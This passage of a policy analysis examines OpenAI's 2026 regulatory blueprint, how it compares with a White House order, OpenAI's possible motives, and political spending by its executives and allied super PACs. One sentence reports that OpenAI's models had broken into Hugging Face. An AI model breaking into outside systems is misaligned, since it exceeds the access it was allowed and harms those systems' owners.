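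Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, so the sponsors will have to win over either the president or a large number of Republicans. Preemption is the most obvious thing they could offer in return.

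## How commentators read the split

Reporters who compared the blueprint with the June order disagreed about how much the two differed. Politico called OpenAI's proposal a "significant split" from the order, while SiliconANGLE wrote that it "differs slightly". OpenAI's executives sounded largely in agreement with the White House. Altman posted that the order "gets the balance right", and Lehane called it a "validation" of the company's work on a regulatory framework.

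### How large the disagreement was

All four descriptions are defensible because they compare different things. Politico looked at whether testing is compulsory and which agency runs it, and the two documents are opposed on both points. SiliconANGLE's article, which uses the word "slightly", covers the choice of agency and the secret threshold but leaves out the biggest difference, which is that OpenAI wants compulsory testing.

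Altman's post was about aims that the order and the blueprint share. Just before the line about balance, he wrote that the US should build the best models, make sure they are safe and get cyber tools to "trusted defenders". He didn't mention who should test models or whether developers may refuse. A president probably can't impose most of the blueprint's duties without Congress, so Altman could think the order was about right for an executive order and still want a stronger law.

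Lehane could call the order a validation because it accepted that the government should examine powerful models early, which the administration had been slow to do. He told reporters at the same briefing that "we're going to need to even do more as we go forward", according to Claims Journal.

The split would also be smaller at first. Until CAISI was ready, testing would stay voluntary under either plan, and the main difference would be which agency led.

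OpenAI's stated purpose and the order's are further apart than Altman's post suggests. Section 1 of the order credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation", and most of the rest is about defending computers. OpenAI writes that decisions about "the pace of AI innovation" should go through democratic processes. That would give the government a say in how fast the technology develops, which the order does not provide for.

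For anyone drafting a bill, "significant" is the better description. But neither plan would let the government block a release, which may be why OpenAI's proposal caused so little alarm among Republicans. After meeting Altman, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNBC that they had discussed a "light touch" framework, The Next Web reported.

### Who was missing from the first reports

The White House did not immediately respond when Politico asked about the blueprint, and it doesn't seem to have replied publicly since. But its later decisions went against OpenAI on CAISI's role and on publishing the framework.

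White House officials have been blunter about Dean Ball, who called the blueprint reasonable in June and later took a job at OpenAI, than about the blueprint itself. After he took the job, officials warned the company that hiring him could damage its relationship with the administration, according to a New York Post report summarised by SmarterX. One described Ball as "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant". The dispute was about Ball's account of his time in government, so it is weak evidence of what officials think of the blueprint.

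The early articles in Politico, SiliconANGLE, Claims Journal and The Next Web relied mainly on OpenAI's executives. None quoted a small AI company, a developer of open-weight models or a state legislator, although the blueprint would take power away from state legislatures.

Open-weight developers had reason to object, because the blueprint never mentions them. Its federal purchasing rule calls for evaluating systems "as deployed", including their safeguards, rather than the underlying model alone. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can submit one finished product, but an open-weight developer doesn't control how others run its model, so each contractor that builds on the model might need a separate evaluation. By September, OpenAI was saying frontier rules should not become a way to regulate open-weight models, but it hadn't explained how this purchasing rule would treat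 them.

The American Innovators Network, the closest thing to a start-up lobby in this debate, opposed both New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so it would presumably dislike a federal law based on them. But Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms, backs the network, whose views may therefore differ from those of a typical small company.

### Why OpenAI published it

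Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, noted that most of the early commentary was about why OpenAI had written the paper. There are at least five plausible reasons, and several could apply at once.

The most straightforward reading is that the company had become more worried about its technology. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) quotes Lehane as saying in March 2025 that "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity". By June 2026, OpenAI was reporting early signs of recursive self-improvement and asking for compulsory tests. It then asked for further duties in September, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, and for limits on capability in November, which it had no need to do if it had only wanted good publicity in June.

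OpenAI's conduct just before June makes this harder to accept as the full explanation. The company had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. After employees objected, it dropped its support and endorsed SB 315. In the weeks before the blueprint came out, employees also approached the global affairs team about OpenAI's policy work and political ties. Some of the change may therefore have come from staff pressure, which suggests that the company's leaders needed some persuading but not that the change was insincere.

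The second explanation is that OpenAI wanted to influence how agencies carried out the order. A Bloomberg report in Claims Journal noted that the order left many details open for 60 days, and that OpenAI was asking for a larger role for CAISI and more disclosure of test results. Lehane confirmed in July that the company was in "constructive discussions" with the administration and others shaping the framework. Lehane had also become more cautious about CAISI. The blueprint calls it the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety", but in July he wrote only that Congress should "carefully consider" its role at the centre of testing.

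If this was the plan, it mostly failed. The labs kept their freedom to run A/B tests, but CAISI got no announced role and the framework stayed unpublished. The 60-day window explains the blueprint's timing well but not most of its contents, because agencies could not have created audit duties, whistleblower protections or preemption by August. OpenAI was also already talking to officials privately, so it didn't need a public paper to reach them.

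The third explanation is that OpenAI accepts modest federal duties in return for an end to state regulation. Khan writes that the blueprint specifies its faster structural elements, "preemption above all", in far more detail than the testing methods and institutions they depend on. This overstates the detail on preemption, since the clause is one sentence long and doesn't define the risks it covers. But preemption is the part that Congress could enact fastest.

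OpenAI's history also supports this reading. The company wanted preemption in 2025, when it offered only voluntary cooperation, and still wanted it in 2026, when it offered to accept legal duties. It seems to have increased its offer to get the same thing. The duties would also burden OpenAI less than a lab starting from nothing, because OpenAI already submits models for testing and publishes a safety framework.

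However, uniform rules may matter more to OpenAI than preemption. In an interview with Politico, Lehane described getting large states to copy one another to "de facto create a national standard". Politico called this a backup strategy for a deadlocked Congress and said OpenAI wanted laws "that the industry can live with". OpenAI endorsed SB 315, including its audit provisions, without getting preemption in return. Lehane also left preemption out of his posts in July and September. The trade of new duties for preemption still best explains the blueprint's structure, but OpenAI's later behaviour suggests that it will accept some new duties without preemption.

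Others suspect that OpenAI wants to protect established companies. The news site Forkast wrote that OpenAI's strategy would push lawmakers towards an "incumbent-friendly regulatory regime". In the blueprint, OpenAI promises to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law", but Khan's point that audits and evaluations are a heavier burden for new entrants is a good reason to doubt that promise.

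Keeping out competitors is a weaker motive, though. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would have no testing duty, and OpenAI opposed an approval requirement, which would have been a much higher barrier to new competitors. The order's unpublished framework, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped edit, may favour incumbents more than a public law would.

The last explanation is the share listing that OpenAI was preparing in June, which may have made the company want clear rules but can't explain why it chose these ones. Investors like predictable rules, and a company about to sell shares has an obvious interest in avoiding a government veto over its products. But OpenAI asked for more regulation in September, when the listing was no longer imminent. Semafor had already relayed a New York Times report in June that executives were considering a delay because SpaceX's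 volatile market debut had unnerved them. A better counterexample is Anthropic, which was preparing its own listing when it proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models.

Party politics may also have contributed to the split. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* read an earlier OpenAI paper on industrial policy as an appeal to the party likely to win the midterms. The June blueprint would fit that pattern, because it asks for more regulation than the White House wanted and Democrats later won. But Altman praised Trump's order in the same week and met leaders of both parties, so OpenAI seems to have been trying to stay on good terms with both.

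### Whether the money matched the paper

Mowshowitz welcomed the blueprint on two conditions. The political groups OpenAI supports had to take the same position as the company, and the "underhanded tactics especially false flags" had to stop. He was referring to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

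OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published the day before the date on the blueprint, states that the company has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and has no employee-funded committee. However, OpenAI spent $1.2 million on federal lobbying between April and June, according to the campaign finance group Issue One, compared with Anthropic's $1.97 million and Meta's nearly $6 million.

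The large political donations came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* used federal election records to report the couple's donations and Altman's. Fearn (2026) reported the staff donations in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

| Whose money | Where it went | Amount |
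|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Super PACs, candidates and campaigns | None, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | $1.2 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future, a super PAC | $25 million in 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC | $25 million in 2025 |
| Sam Altman | Trump's inauguration fund | $1 million after the 2024 election |
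| Sam Altman | Mark Warner Victory Fund and the Democratic Party of Virginia | $13,600 in 2025 |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC for tighter safety rules | More than $215,000 by July 2026 |

Leading the Future's aims were close to the White House's. When the super PAC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would align with David Sacks' stance on regulation. Last year it and its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the super PAC $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

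The clearest conflict with the blueprint was in New York. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost that June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against Bores, while the company's blueprint treats the RAISE Act as a foundation for federal law.

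A smaller conflict concerned audits. On May 28, Build American AI backed SB 315 but criticised its requirement for outside audits, warning that they could become politicised. In the blueprint, dated five days later, OpenAI asks Congress to require such audits every year.

OpenAI's claim to be separate from the network is also open to question. Transformer reports that Lehane advised on setting it up. It also obtained messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. In one he named OpenAI as one of his four funders, and in another he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that the company gave money, and an OpenAI spokesperson said Lehane has no current involvement. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused the company of "outright lies" about its role. Election records list the Brockmans and not OpenAI as donors to the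 super PAC, which supports the company's denial on that point. The records don't show who funded Build American AI, because the nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors.

Anthropic has given millions of dollars of company money to a nonprofit linked to Public First, the rival network that favours stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that none of the money could go towards elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

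Leading the Future had announced $50 million from the couple, but Brockman told staff in June that they had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about the distraction, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

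Mowshowitz's first condition is only partly met. Leading the Future eventually endorsed the RAISE Act, but in November Stan still described its goal as light regulation under national rules that override state laws. His second condition is further from being met. Days after OpenAI's June 1 statement criticised political groups that disguise who they are, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the midterms, so Brockman's donation may still help elect opponents of the rules OpenAI says it wants.
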